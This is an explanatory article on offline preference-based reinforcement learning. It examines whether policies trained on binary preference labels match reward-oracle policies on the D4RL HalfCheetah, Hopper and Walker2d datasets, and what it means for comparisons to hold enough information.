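# Can a policy trained on preference comparisons match one trained on the true rewards?

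## Background: rewards, comparisons and the reward oracle

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, receives a number (the reward) for the immediate result, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the program instead gets pairs of recorded behaviour, with the better of each pair marked, and learns from these marks how to act. A mark carries less detail than a number at every step, so a program that learns from comparisons would be expected to do worse, and it often does. However, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, found that on recorded data from simulated robots, a program trained on comparisons sometimes did about as well as the same program trained on the true rewards. They suggested that the rewards hold more information than is needed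 to learn a good policy.

### A robot learning to run

One of those robots is the example throughout. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, part of the manual for a widely used library of simulated tasks, describes a two-dimensional robot with nine body parts that has to run to the right as fast as it can. Every 0.05 seconds, the program reads the robot's *state*, 17 numbers for the positions and velocities of its parts. It then outputs an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the thighs, shins and feet. The *reward* for that step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A robot moving at 5 metres per second with every torque at half strength gets a reward of 5 − 0.15 = 4.85.

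A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Here it is a neural network with 17 inputs and six outputs. Running the policy for an episode of 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, produces a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory. A *segment* is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory; 20 steps of HalfCheetah last one simulated second.

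The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. In training, most algorithms shrink later rewards slightly by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, so that the quantity they maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where π is the policy and r(s, a) the reward for taking action a in state s. Many of them get there through a *value function* Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and obeying the policy afterwards. They build the estimate recursively: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next.

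### Learning from a fixed record

In the usual, online form of reinforcement learning, the program learns by trying things out. In offline reinforcement learning, it must produce a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new interaction. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as a case where the offline form may be the only option, since no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals already hold records of treatments and outcomes.

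A policy that improves on the recorded behaviour must act differently from it, and the data don't include the outcomes of those different actions. The recursion for Q makes this worse, because valuing a step requires the value of the next action, which may not appear in the data. The network has to estimate that value. Some estimates are too high, and an algorithm that looks for the highest value will choose those actions. In online training, the robot would try the action and fall over, and the estimate would come down, but in offline training the error remains and spreads back to earlier steps.

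A strong online algorithm can fail completely when trained offline, even with the true rewards. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, trained one such algorithm, soft actor-critic, on a million recorded steps from a mediocre HalfCheetah policy. It scored −4.3 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Imitating the recorded actions, which ignores rewards, scored 36.1, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm designed for offline data, scored 44.4.

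CQL adds *pessimism*, the tendency to avoid behaviour that the data do not contain. Online algorithms often favour such behaviour instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, explains that inflated estimates for unfamiliar actions are useful online because they lead the program to collect the missing data. An offline algorithm cannot collect more data, so a pessimistic one subtracts from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. Other algorithms get a similar effect by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

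Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate the principle with a single choice among several options. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that option A occurs 1,000 times in the record with an average of 0.80, and that option B occurs four times with an average of 0.95. A standard 95% confidence interval reaches down to 0.76 for A and 0.27 for B. A learner that goes by averages picks B, while a pessimistic learner picks A because it has the higher lower bound. If the intervals hold, the pessimistic learner's loss relative to the truly best option is at most the gap between the best option's true mean and its lower bound. This is because the chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's. The limit on the loss does not depend on how badly the record misjudges the other options.

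The same reasoning applies to whole policies, with *coverage* in place of sample counts. Coverage is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. A common measure is C, the largest ratio between how often the policy would visit a state and action and how often that pair occurs in the data. If a fast runner would spend a tenth of its time in a stride that makes up one hundredth of the data, C is at least 10. In Jiang and Xie's guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm, the shortfall against a given policy grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded steps, so if C is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires ten times the data. A pessimistic algorithm needs a small C only for the policy it is compared with, while an algorithm without pessimism needs a small C for every policy it might consider. The comparison policy can be any that the data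 cover well, even if they don't cover the optimal one.

Good labels do not make up for states missing from the data. Levine and colleagues describe a result for a learner that is told the best action in every recorded state, which is better feedback than any reward. Its mistakes can still grow with the square of the episode's length, because one mistake can take it into states outside the data, where it makes more. If it could gather more labelled data in the states it reaches, its mistakes would grow only in proportion to the length.

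### From comparisons to a policy

The practice of fitting a reward to comparisons of segments goes back, in its present form, to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short film clips of a robot or game. The viewer could choose one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them. To turn these answers into a reward, they used the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. If segments σ₁ and σ₂ have returns R(σ₁) and R(σ₂), the probability of preferring the first is

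$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}.$$

Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a return difference of 2 gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the odds of a win. The returns here are undiscounted sums, on the assumption that the viewer does not care when in the clip the rewards come.

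The probabilities depend on the scale of the reward. If two one-second HalfCheetah clips show equal effort but one robot runs 0.1 metres per second faster, their returns differ by 2, because the difference counts at each of 20 steps. With a difference of half a metre per second, the label is almost certain to favour the faster robot. Most experiments in the field use *synthetic preferences*, labels that a program draws from the formula using the true reward, so the scale affects how many labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues brought all rewards into the range from −1 to 1 before drawing their labels.

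The formula uses only the difference between returns, so adding the same amount to the return of every segment changes no comparison. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any increasing function in place of the logistic one, and the same is true there. A preference dataset can therefore show that one second of running was better than another, but not the return of either.

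The usual way from such a dataset to a policy has two stages. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, set it out for the fully offline case:

1. Fit a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. Training adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry formula, with predicted rewards in place of true ones, assigns the highest possible probability to the recorded preferences.
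2. Relabel the data, writing the model's prediction at every step where the true reward would have stood, and run an ordinary offline algorithm on the result.

Neither stage requires the robot to move. In the first stage, the network has to estimate a reward for each step, although a preference reflects only the total over a 20-step segment. It divides the credit among the steps using what it has learned from many pairs. The offline algorithm then treats these estimates as the true rewards. It is pessimistic about actions missing from the record, but it doesn't correct for errors in the reward model. Zhan and colleagues analyse a more cautious method, which keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. They note that this step is computationally hard in general. Xu and colleagues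 instead dropped the reward model and gave +1 to each step of a preferred segment and −1 to each step of a rejected one.

### The D4RL datasets and scores

Most of the evidence on whether any of this matches true rewards comes from D4RL, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task consists of a fixed dataset for training and a simulator for the final test. The simulator measures return with the true reward, whatever labels the policy learned from. To make robots comparable, D4RL converts the average return into a normalised score:

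$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

Uniformly random actions score 0. For the running robots, a score of 100 is the return of a policy trained online with soft actor-critic. On HalfCheetah, this expert policy earns 12,135 per episode, about 12 per step, and a raw return of 4,196 becomes a score of 36.1. Some offline policies score above 100. As *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, all datasets for one robot share the same two reference returns, so a score of 60 means roughly the same running speed whichever dataset the policy was trained on.

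Three kinds of dataset recur, for HalfCheetah and for two other simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.

| Dataset | How Fu and colleagues made it | Steps for HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Stop the training of a policy early, then record that policy | 1,000,000 |
| Medium-replay | Keep everything recorded during training, up to the medium level | 101,000 |
| Medium-expert | Mix medium and expert behaviour in equal parts | 2,000,000 |

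The medium policy reaches about a third of the expert's performance, according to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its data are uniform and mediocre. The medium-replay data are smaller but far more varied, ranging from early, unskilled attempts to competent movement, so a learner can gain much by distinguishing good behavior from bad. In the medium-expert data, half of the steps already come from the expert. In Fu and colleagues' tests, imitation without any reward scored 111.9 on the medium-expert data for Hopper, but only 35.8 for HalfCheetah, no better than on the medium data. The labels may therefore contribute a good deal or almost nothing to a high score on medium-expert data, depending on the robot.

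### The reward oracle

Researchers judge a policy trained on preferences by comparing it with a *reward oracle*, the policy that the same algorithm produces from the same states and actions with the true rewards. The two training runs differ only in whether the labels are preferences or true rewards.

Despite its name, a reward oracle can perform poorly, because its labels are perfect but its data and algorithm still limit it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the oracle for Hopper on medium data scored 57.16, far below the expert, because the data recorded mediocre hopping and gave a pessimistic learner little else to learn from. The choice of algorithm matters as much. The offline algorithms that Fu and colleagues tested scored from −0.8 to 64.7 when trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data with the true rewards. Each of those policies would be the oracle for its own algorithm, so a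 policy trained on preferences could match the worst of them and still perform badly.

A policy trained on preference labels can also score higher than the oracle. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, Xu and colleagues' binary labels led to a score of 92.17 ± 1.67, against 87.12 ± 11.39 for the oracle. The oracle's spread is so wide that this lead may be luck, but the oracle's definition doesn't rule out a real one. An offline algorithm maximises a cautious estimate of return computed from limited data, and the policy with the best estimate may not be the one that runs fastest in the simulator. Other labels can therefore lead the algorithm to a better policy than the true rewards do.

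Equal scores therefore don't show whether the comparisons preserved what a good policy needs from the rewards or whether the result depended little on the labels. Xu and colleagues believe that their method can compete with the oracle because "the reward dataset already contains more than enough information", so the comparisons suffice even though they carry less. But the two runs also share a record and a pessimistic algorithm, and these may have determined most of the score regardless of the labels.

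## The experiment behind the claim: binary labels against true rewards

Binary reward labelling (BRL), the method with which Xu, Zhu and colleagues sometimes matched the oracle, puts a fixed rule in place of the reward model. It needs a preference dataset and any ordinary offline algorithm:

1. In each pair, write a reward of +1 at every step of the preferred segment and −1 at every step of the rejected one.
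2. Where the same state and action occur in several segments, use the average of their labels.
3. Run the offline algorithm on the result as if the labels were true rewards.

The rule gives every step in a segment the same label, however good or bad that step was. If a HalfCheetah robot stumbles for a few steps but then runs well enough for the segment to win its comparison, the stumbling steps get +1 like the rest, and a good stride in a losing segment gets −1.

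### Why +1 and −1 are the best-fitting labels

Crude as they look, no other labels between −1 and 1 fit the preferences better, provided that no state-action pair occurs twice. Xu and colleagues' proof is short. Take N pairs of segments, each T steps long, and write r⁺ for the labels in the preferred segment of a pair and r⁻ for those in the rejected one. The misfit between labels and preferences is

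$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} F\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{+}_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{-}_{i,t}\right),$$

where F is any decreasing function, so that the misfit shrinks as the preferred segment's return pulls ahead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, F(x) = log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preference. Raising any single r⁺ widens the difference in its own pair and so lowers G. It has no effect on the other pairs, because no other pair contains that step. The best value for every r⁺ is therefore the highest one allowed, +1, and by the same reasoning the best value for every r⁻ is −1.

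The proof needs the bound because, without it, doubling any set of labels that predicts every preference correctly would improve the fit, so no set would be best. The proof also needs the steps to be distinct, because a step in both a winning and a losing segment pulls G in opposite directions. A robot with continuous states and actions almost never repeats a step exactly, but segments cut at random from one record can overlap, as they did in the main experiments. Xu and colleagues also ran BRL on segments without overlap and found similar scores.

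"Best-fitting" here means closest to the observed labels, including their noise. When two returns differ by 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the worse segment a 12% chance of winning. If it wins, every step of the better segment is labelled −1 in BRL, which is a perfect fit under the lemma. With 20 steps per segment, the binary labels make the two returns differ by 40. Under the formula, the recorded preference is then almost certain (the chance of the opposite label is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸), even if the true odds were close to even. Xu and colleagues attribute BRL's advantage over reward modelling to labels that are more accurate "with respect to the preference signals". That is true, but such labels can still misrepresent the true reward.

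A reward model smooths out some of this noise, because a neural network tends to give similar steps similar rewards and correct labels outweigh a mistaken one nearby. BRL leaves the smoothing to the offline algorithm's networks. Xu and colleagues show that, for a single pair, fitting a reward network to the ±1 labels moves its weights in the same direction as fitting it to the preference itself. If F is linear, the two updates differ only by a constant factor. The logistic loss is not linear, so its updates shrink for pairs the network already predicts well, while the binary labels keep pushing every pair equally hard. Both methods start from the same preference data, so a difference between their scores cannot come from one having more information.

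### The comparison with true rewards

Xu and colleagues used nine D4RL datasets, covering three types of data for each of three robots. They paired 20-step segments at random and sampled one synthetic preference per pair from the rescaled rewards.

Xu and colleagues compared BRL with two other ways of using the labels: the usual method of training a reward model and then applying an offline algorithm, and inverse preference learning (IPL), which Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh developed to avoid needing a reward model. IPL recovers the reward for each step by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from Q(s, a). Every value function therefore implies a set of rewards, and IPL adjusts Q until those rewards predict the preferences. IPL was also designed to use unlabelled behaviour, so Xu and colleagues gave it the whole D4RL dataset, which was more data than BRL had.

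BRL was almost always better than both. Against the oracle, the result depends heavily on the type of data.

| Dataset type | BRL, total for three robots | Oracle, total for three robots | BRL as a share of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 299.7 | 296.6 | 101% |
| Medium | 162.0 | 236.0 | 69% |
| Medium-replay | 125.2 | 232.1 | 54% |

The match between BRL and the oracle applies to medium-expert data. Even there, BRL's small lead comes from HalfCheetah, where it scored 92.17 and the oracle scored 87.12. BRL was about two points behind on Hopper and Walker2d together.

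The medium total is less trustworthy than the other two because of one odd oracle score, 98.05 on HalfCheetah. At that score, the policy runs nearly as fast as the expert, although it learned from data recorded at about a third of the expert's speed. CQL scored 44.4 on the same data in Fu and colleagues' tests. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, reports 47.3 for an oracle that used implicit Q-learning (IQL), another pessimistic algorithm.

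The BRL paper tested four offline algorithms, and its text does not say which of them produced the main results. A separate comparison on HalfCheetah medium-expert gives a clue:

| Offline algorithm | BRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 85.4 ± 4.4 | 91.3 ± 3.4 |
| CQL | 91.9 ± 2.0 | 86.0 ± 5.9 |
| COMBO, which also learns a model of the robot's movements | 100.0 ± 3.3 | 97.8 ± 0.9 |

The main scores on this dataset are closest to the CQL row. But CQL is unlikely to reach 98.05 on medium data, so that score came either from a different algorithm or from a mistake. If 47.3 replaced it and nothing else changed, the oracle's medium total would be about 185, and BRL would trail by 23 points instead of 74. BRL's 107-point deficit on medium-replay does not depend on this score.

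In the same comparison, BRL's lead on HalfCheetah does not hold for every algorithm. BRL is ahead with CQL, but the oracle is ahead by about as much with IQL. It is safer to say that the two perform about equally well on this dataset, whichever of the three algorithms they use.

### A binary label is a noisy win rate

Why should labels this crude be enough for medium-expert data and not for medium-replay? Much of the answer follows from what a label is on average. Take a segment τ with return R(τ) and compare it with a segment τ′ drawn at random from the data. Its chance of winning, averaged over all the opponents it might meet, is

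$$w(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau) - R(\tau'))}}\right].$$

BRL gives the segment +1 with probability w and −1 with probability 1 − w, so its expected label is

$$w(\tau) - \left(1 - w(\tau)\right) = 2w(\tau) - 1.$$

This is a win rate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In voting and ranking theory, the chance of beating a randomly chosen rival is called a Borda score, and *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses it to rank items from noisy comparisons. A higher return improves a segment's chance of beating each rival, so it also raises the segment's average chance of winning. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a general class of choice models, in which the chance of winning may be any non-decreasing function of the difference in scores. So in expectation, binary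 labels put segments in the same order as their true returns, although BRL never estimates a return.

A single label gives little information about w. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) scores items by wins divided by comparisons and notes that this ratio approaches the Borda score only as the number of comparisons per item grows. A segment that occurs in one pair has only one comparison, so the averaging has to happen across similar segments, inside the value network. Under the usual squared-error training, the network's output moves towards the mean of its training labels. For a given step, that mean reflects the win rate of all the segments that contain similar steps, so the credit for a good movement spreads over about a second of running.

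In medium-expert data, binary labels are enough because they separate expert segments from medium ones. The HalfCheetah expert earns about 12 per step and the medium policy about 4. Suppose that scaling the rewards to between −1 and 1 divides them by 8. Over a 20-step segment, the expert's return is then 20 higher, and the medium segment wins about twice in a billion comparisons. An expert segment faces medium segments half the time and almost always wins, and it wins half of its comparisons with other expert segments. Its win rate is therefore 0.75 and its expected label +0.5, while a medium segment has a win rate of 0.25 and an expected label of −0.5. About 24 labels for each type of segment are enough to separate these averages by four standard errors, and the dataset has two million steps, or 100,000 segments. True rewards would also rank the expert's strides against each other, but a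 policy that reproduces the expert half of the data already scores about 100.

Medium-replay data have no such division because they cover a continuous range of skill. If the returns are spread evenly and widely enough that the better segment nearly always wins, a segment's win rate is its percentile, and segments at the 50th and 55th percentiles have expected labels of 0 and 0.1. Separating them by four standard errors takes about 3,200 labels for each segment, and the whole HalfCheetah medium-replay dataset contains only about 5,000 separate segments. The true rewards distinguish the two immediately. Better-chosen comparisons would also distinguish them with far fewer labels. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* inserts each new segment into a ranked list by binary search, and if the answers are reliable, four or five comparisons are enough to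 place it among 20.

Medium data have the opposite problem, because one policy produced all the segments and they are much alike. If their rescaled returns have a standard deviation of 0.25, a segment one standard deviation above the average wins only 56% of its comparisons. Its expected label is +0.12, and nearly all of the variation in the labels is due to chance.

Win rates also distort the distances between segments. The expected label rises steeply where the data contain many segments with similar returns and levels off where they contain few. If the best 5% of segments have returns from 10 to 20 and nearly always beat worse ones, their expected labels lie between 0.9 and 1, so doubling the return from 10 to 20 adds at most 0.1. The segments are still ranked correctly, but policy training adds up labels over many steps, and the wrong distances can make the total higher for a worse action.

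Xu and colleagues tried drawing ten labels for every pair instead of one, which should reduce the noise, but the scores barely changed (90.8 against 91.9 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, and 31.1 against 32.0 on Hopper medium-replay). This result doesn't rule out this account, because all ten labels compare the same two segments. When returns vary widely, the winner of most pairs is hardly in doubt, so most of the randomness in a segment's label comes from which segment it is paired with, and repeating the comparison doesn't reduce that. Comparing each segment with ten different segments would have been a better test.

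### The size test and "more than enough information"

Xu and colleagues believe the match occurs because the comparisons are "still enough for an efficient learner to find a high-performing policy", but they did not set up an experiment to test this. The closest they came was a series of runs on smaller datasets, in which they reduced the oracle's data along with the preference data.

| Share of the data | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
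|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah medium-expert** | | | | |
| Oracle | 85.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 |
| BRL | 91.9 | 89.7 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Reward model | 43.1 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| IPL | 35.4 | 32.9 | 34.4 | 32.4 |
| **Hopper medium-replay** | | | | |
| Oracle | 76.7 | 55.8 | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| BRL | 32.0 | 29.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Reward model | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| IPL | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 8.3 |

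On HalfCheetah, the oracle performs almost as well with a tenth of its data as with all of it. Xu and colleagues think it was probably already getting all it could from this dataset, which would mean the full dataset has more information than it needs. BRL can lose half of the data without much harm, but with only a tenth it falls 19 points behind the oracle. Since the oracle does well on the same tenth, the states in it are good enough, so BRL's shortfall must come from the labels or from how it uses them.

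On Hopper, the oracle has no more rewards than it needs. Its average falls by about 21 points when the data are halved, although the runs at that size vary too much (± 37.4) for the exact figure to mean much, and its score collapses at a fifth of the data. Even with the full dataset, BRL scores less than half as much as the oracle. The two datasets therefore fit the explanation that comparisons do as well as rewards only where there are more rewards than the oracle needs.

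This is weaker support than it may seem, partly because it comes from only two datasets. In addition, each cut removed states as well as labels, so the oracle may have collapsed on Hopper mainly because the data covered fewer states, and not because of how much information the rewards carried. Removing only labels and keeping all the states would have separated these explanations. The paper also has no wrong-reward control, so it doesn't show how well the same algorithm would have done with meaningless labels.

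On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the reward model learned from the same comparisons as BRL but scored 43.1 against BRL's 91.9. This shows that the record and a pessimistic algorithm do not reach 92 with just any labels. It also means that a standard method can fail to find a good policy even when the comparisons hold enough information for one. The explanation allows for this case because it specifies an "efficient learner". But if a match counts as evidence that the information was enough, and any failure can be blamed on an inefficient learner, no score could count against the explanation. It needs a definition of "enough" that does not depend on how well some algorithm did.

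### The gap between the labels

Xu and colleagues give another reason for BRL's advantage over reward modelling. The average difference between the labels of preferred and rejected segments was about 1.9 for BRL and 0.4 for the reward model. They took the larger gap to mean that BRL keeps more of the information in the preferences.

The gap does not measure information. If a coin toss had decided every preference, the labels would contain no information about the reward, but BRL would still assign +1 to one segment in each pair and −1 to the other, for a gap of 2. In the medium-expert example above, the true rewards of expert and medium segments differ by 1 per step after rescaling. Half of all random pairs contain one segment of each kind, and the segments in the other half differ very little, so the average gap is about 0.5. If the gap measured information, the true rewards would contain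 about a quarter as much as the binary labels, and hardly more than the reward model.

A gap of 0.4 per step still implies a near-certain preference. Over 20 steps it adds up to a return difference of 8, at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred segment a 99.97% chance of winning. A smaller gap can be more accurate if the pairs really were close. In the experiment with ten labels per pair, nine wins out of ten correspond to a return difference of 2.2, or 0.11 per step, and this smaller gap did not lower the scores. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the spread of the labels and their inaccuracy as separate quantities, and averages several reward models to try to balance the two.

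The gap could still matter because CQL fixes the weight of its pessimistic penalty in advance. Small rewards leave the penalty relatively strong, which keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour. The reward model's scores on HalfCheetah medium-expert are consistent with this explanation, but a bad reward model might produce the same scores. They stay between 43 and 49 at every dataset size, close to what imitation achieves. Multiplying the model's outputs by about five would distinguish the two explanations, because it would bring the model's gap up to BRL's without adding any information.

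### The same group's two-step method

In their other paper, Xu, Suresh and colleagues kept the reward model and changed the steps after it. Their method, PRC, fits a reward model to the preferences and trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions. It then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose actions stay close to the imitating network's. If that network outputs a torque of 0.3 for a joint and the permitted radius is 0.1, the policy can choose any torque from 0.2 to 0.4. This is a stricter form of pessimism than a penalty, because the policy cannot take an action outside the range, however high its predicted reward.

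They tested PRC on the same nine datasets, with one million labelled pairs for each. The reward-model column below shows IQL trained on predicted rewards, and the oracle is IQL trained on true rewards.

| Dataset | Oracle | PRC | Reward model | IPL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 47.3 | 47.0 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 46.1 | 43.3 | 40.1 | 34.9 | 32.9 |
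| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 92.1 | 78.4 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 44.5 |
| Hopper medium | 76.1 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 51.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 76.7 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 113.1 | 100.2 | 97.1 | 76.9 | 46.7 |
| Walker2d medium | 84.5 | 84.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 83.1 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 49.3 | 11.6 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 111.5 | 110.4 | 105.7 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
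| Total | 730.5 | 669.6 | 587.4 | 545.7 | 439.0 |

PRC reaches 92% of the oracle's total, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, PRC's second step trains the policy on new experience from the simulator, while the oracle learns only from the recorded data. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, describes the usual second step as online reinforcement learning on the learned reward, and PRC follows that plan. Second, the scores are those of the best policy found at any point in training. Picking that policy requires the true reward and favours methods whose results fluctuate. The score of 87.9 on Walker2d medium-replay, which is above the oracle that the paper calls an upper bound, has a spread of ± 6.1.

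The reward-model column is the fairer test because only its labels differ from the oracle's. The reward model scores 92% of the oracle's total on medium data, 79% on medium-expert and 70% on medium-replay. Medium data give the closest match, the reverse of what BRL's totals suggest, but imitation alone reaches 80% of the oracle's total on those data, which leaves little for any label to add. The reward model recovers 62% of the oracle's lead over imitation on medium data and 49% on each of the other two types. Medium-expert data therefore don't guarantee a match. On HalfCheetah, BRL reached the oracle's level with either CQL or IQL, while the reward model reached about half that level with both.

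Xu, Suresh and colleagues also tested how hard the learned rewards are to optimise. From the same D4RL data, they trained one reward model on the true rewards and another on synthetic preferences. They then ran the same online algorithm on each and measured progress by that model's own predictions. The algorithm soon found high-scoring policies with the first model, but with the second it could take much longer, and in some cases it never found a decent policy. Since they judged each run by the reward it was maximising, errors in that reward cannot explain the difference. The reward learned from preferences was harder to optimise, which can make a policy perform worse than the oracle even when the comparisons contain enough information to match it.

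## What it means for comparisons to hold enough information

Synthetic preferences are computed from the true rewards, so a learner that has those rewards could draw the labels itself, then discard the rewards and run BRL. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) also observe in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that preferences can always be rebuilt from rewards. The reverse is not possible in general.

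Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. If the labels L depend on the reward function R only through the returns G, then

$$I(R; L) \le I(R; G),$$

where I(R; L) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing L reduces the uncertainty about R. The random draw does not get around this limit, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version without probabilities: if two reward functions give the same returns, they also give the same comparisons, so the comparisons leave at least as much ambiguity as the returns.

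"Enough information" therefore cannot mean as much information as the rewards contain. It has to mean enough to choose a policy.

### A definition that leaves out the learner

Let 𝓡(D) be the set of reward functions consistent with a preference dataset D, and let Π be the set of policies that the recorded behaviour allows. For each reward function r in 𝓡(D), let π_r be a policy in Π with the highest expected return under r. The comparisons hold *sufficient information*, to within a margin ε, if

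$$J_*(\pi_r) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_*(\pi) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(D),$$

where J_* is the expected return under the true reward. Whichever consistent reward function a learner settles on, the policy that is best for it then falls at most ε short of the best allowed policy.

The definition of consistency depends on the labels. If they are noiseless, r must rank every compared pair as recorded. With unlimited noisy labels, r must give every pair the correct choice probability. A finite set of noisy labels doesn't sharply separate consistent reward functions from inconsistent ones. The natural choice in that case is the set Zhan and colleagues use, which contains every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one.

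Skalse and colleagues use the same idea with unlimited data and no margin. In their version, a data source is sufficient for a task if any two reward functions that produce the same data also produce the same answer to the task. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) similarly works out which rewards produce the same comparisons, and then what a learner can still guarantee.

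The margin ε matters because Xu and colleagues give their explanation in a weaker and a stronger form. In one passage, they write that the preferences are enough to find a high-performing policy, which allows a generous ε. In another, they write that an agent can still "recover the optimal policy", which requires ε = 0. The set Π matters just as much, because if the record allows only one policy, even an empty set of comparisons is sufficient.

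The definition also assumes that the learner finds the best policy for its reward function, but Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often don't. If a reward function ranks the right policy first and a terrible one second, an algorithm that narrowly misses the optimum would do badly. To guard against this, the comparisons would have to determine the ranking of all policies.

### Counting bits

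A comparison has two possible results, so n comparisons carry at most n bits. The 40 true rewards in a pair of 20-step segments take up 1,280 bits if each is a 32-bit number. But a learner may need very few of those bits, depending on what it has to decide.

If eight segments have different returns and every comparison is correct, finding the best segment takes seven comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one segment and seven must be eliminated. Ranking all eight takes at least 16, because there are 8! = 40,320 possible rankings and 15 comparisons have only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of results, too few to distinguish every ranking. For 5,000 segments, about as many as the HalfCheetah medium-replay data contain, finding the best takes 4,999 comparisons and ranking them all takes at least 54,000.

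These bit counts are only lower limits on the number of comparisons needed. Three bits are enough to name one segment out of eight, but no procedure can find the best one in three comparisons.

The binary-search method in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* ranks M segments using a number of comparisons proportional to M log M, which grows at the same rate as the minimum number needed. The ranking yields M(M − 1)/2 labelled pairs for training a reward model. Most of these labels follow from the others and add no information, although they may help a network use the information already in the ranking.

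A policy seldom depends on the rank of every recorded segment, because segments share features. Suppose the HalfCheetah reward is known to be speed minus c times effort, with c between 0 and 1. The learner can then choose two segments where one robot is faster, the other uses less effort, and the two would tie at c = 0.5. The label halves the range of c, and ten comparisons that each split the remaining range in half narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. A neural network starts with much weaker assumptions about the reward, so it needs many more comparisons.

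### Where order alone fails

In some tasks, even unlimited comparisons are not enough. Suppose three segments have returns of 0, v and 1, where v is between 0 and 1. Noiseless comparisons reveal the order of the segments and nothing more. A policy must then choose between an action that always leads to v and one that leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second action has an expected return of 0.5, so it is better if v = 0.4 and worse if v = 0.6, but both values fit every comparison. A learner can keep its expected loss to at most 0.25 by choosing at random, but it cannot guarantee a smaller loss.

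Economists call the order of the outcomes *ordinal* information and the relative sizes of the gaps between them *cardinal* information. The choice here depends on whether v is closer to 0 or to 1, which is cardinal information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar task in a proof. A safe action is worth 0, while a risky one wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability. Comparisons give the same ranking whether the win is worth 9 or 11, with the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, but the risk is worth taking only if the win is worth 11.

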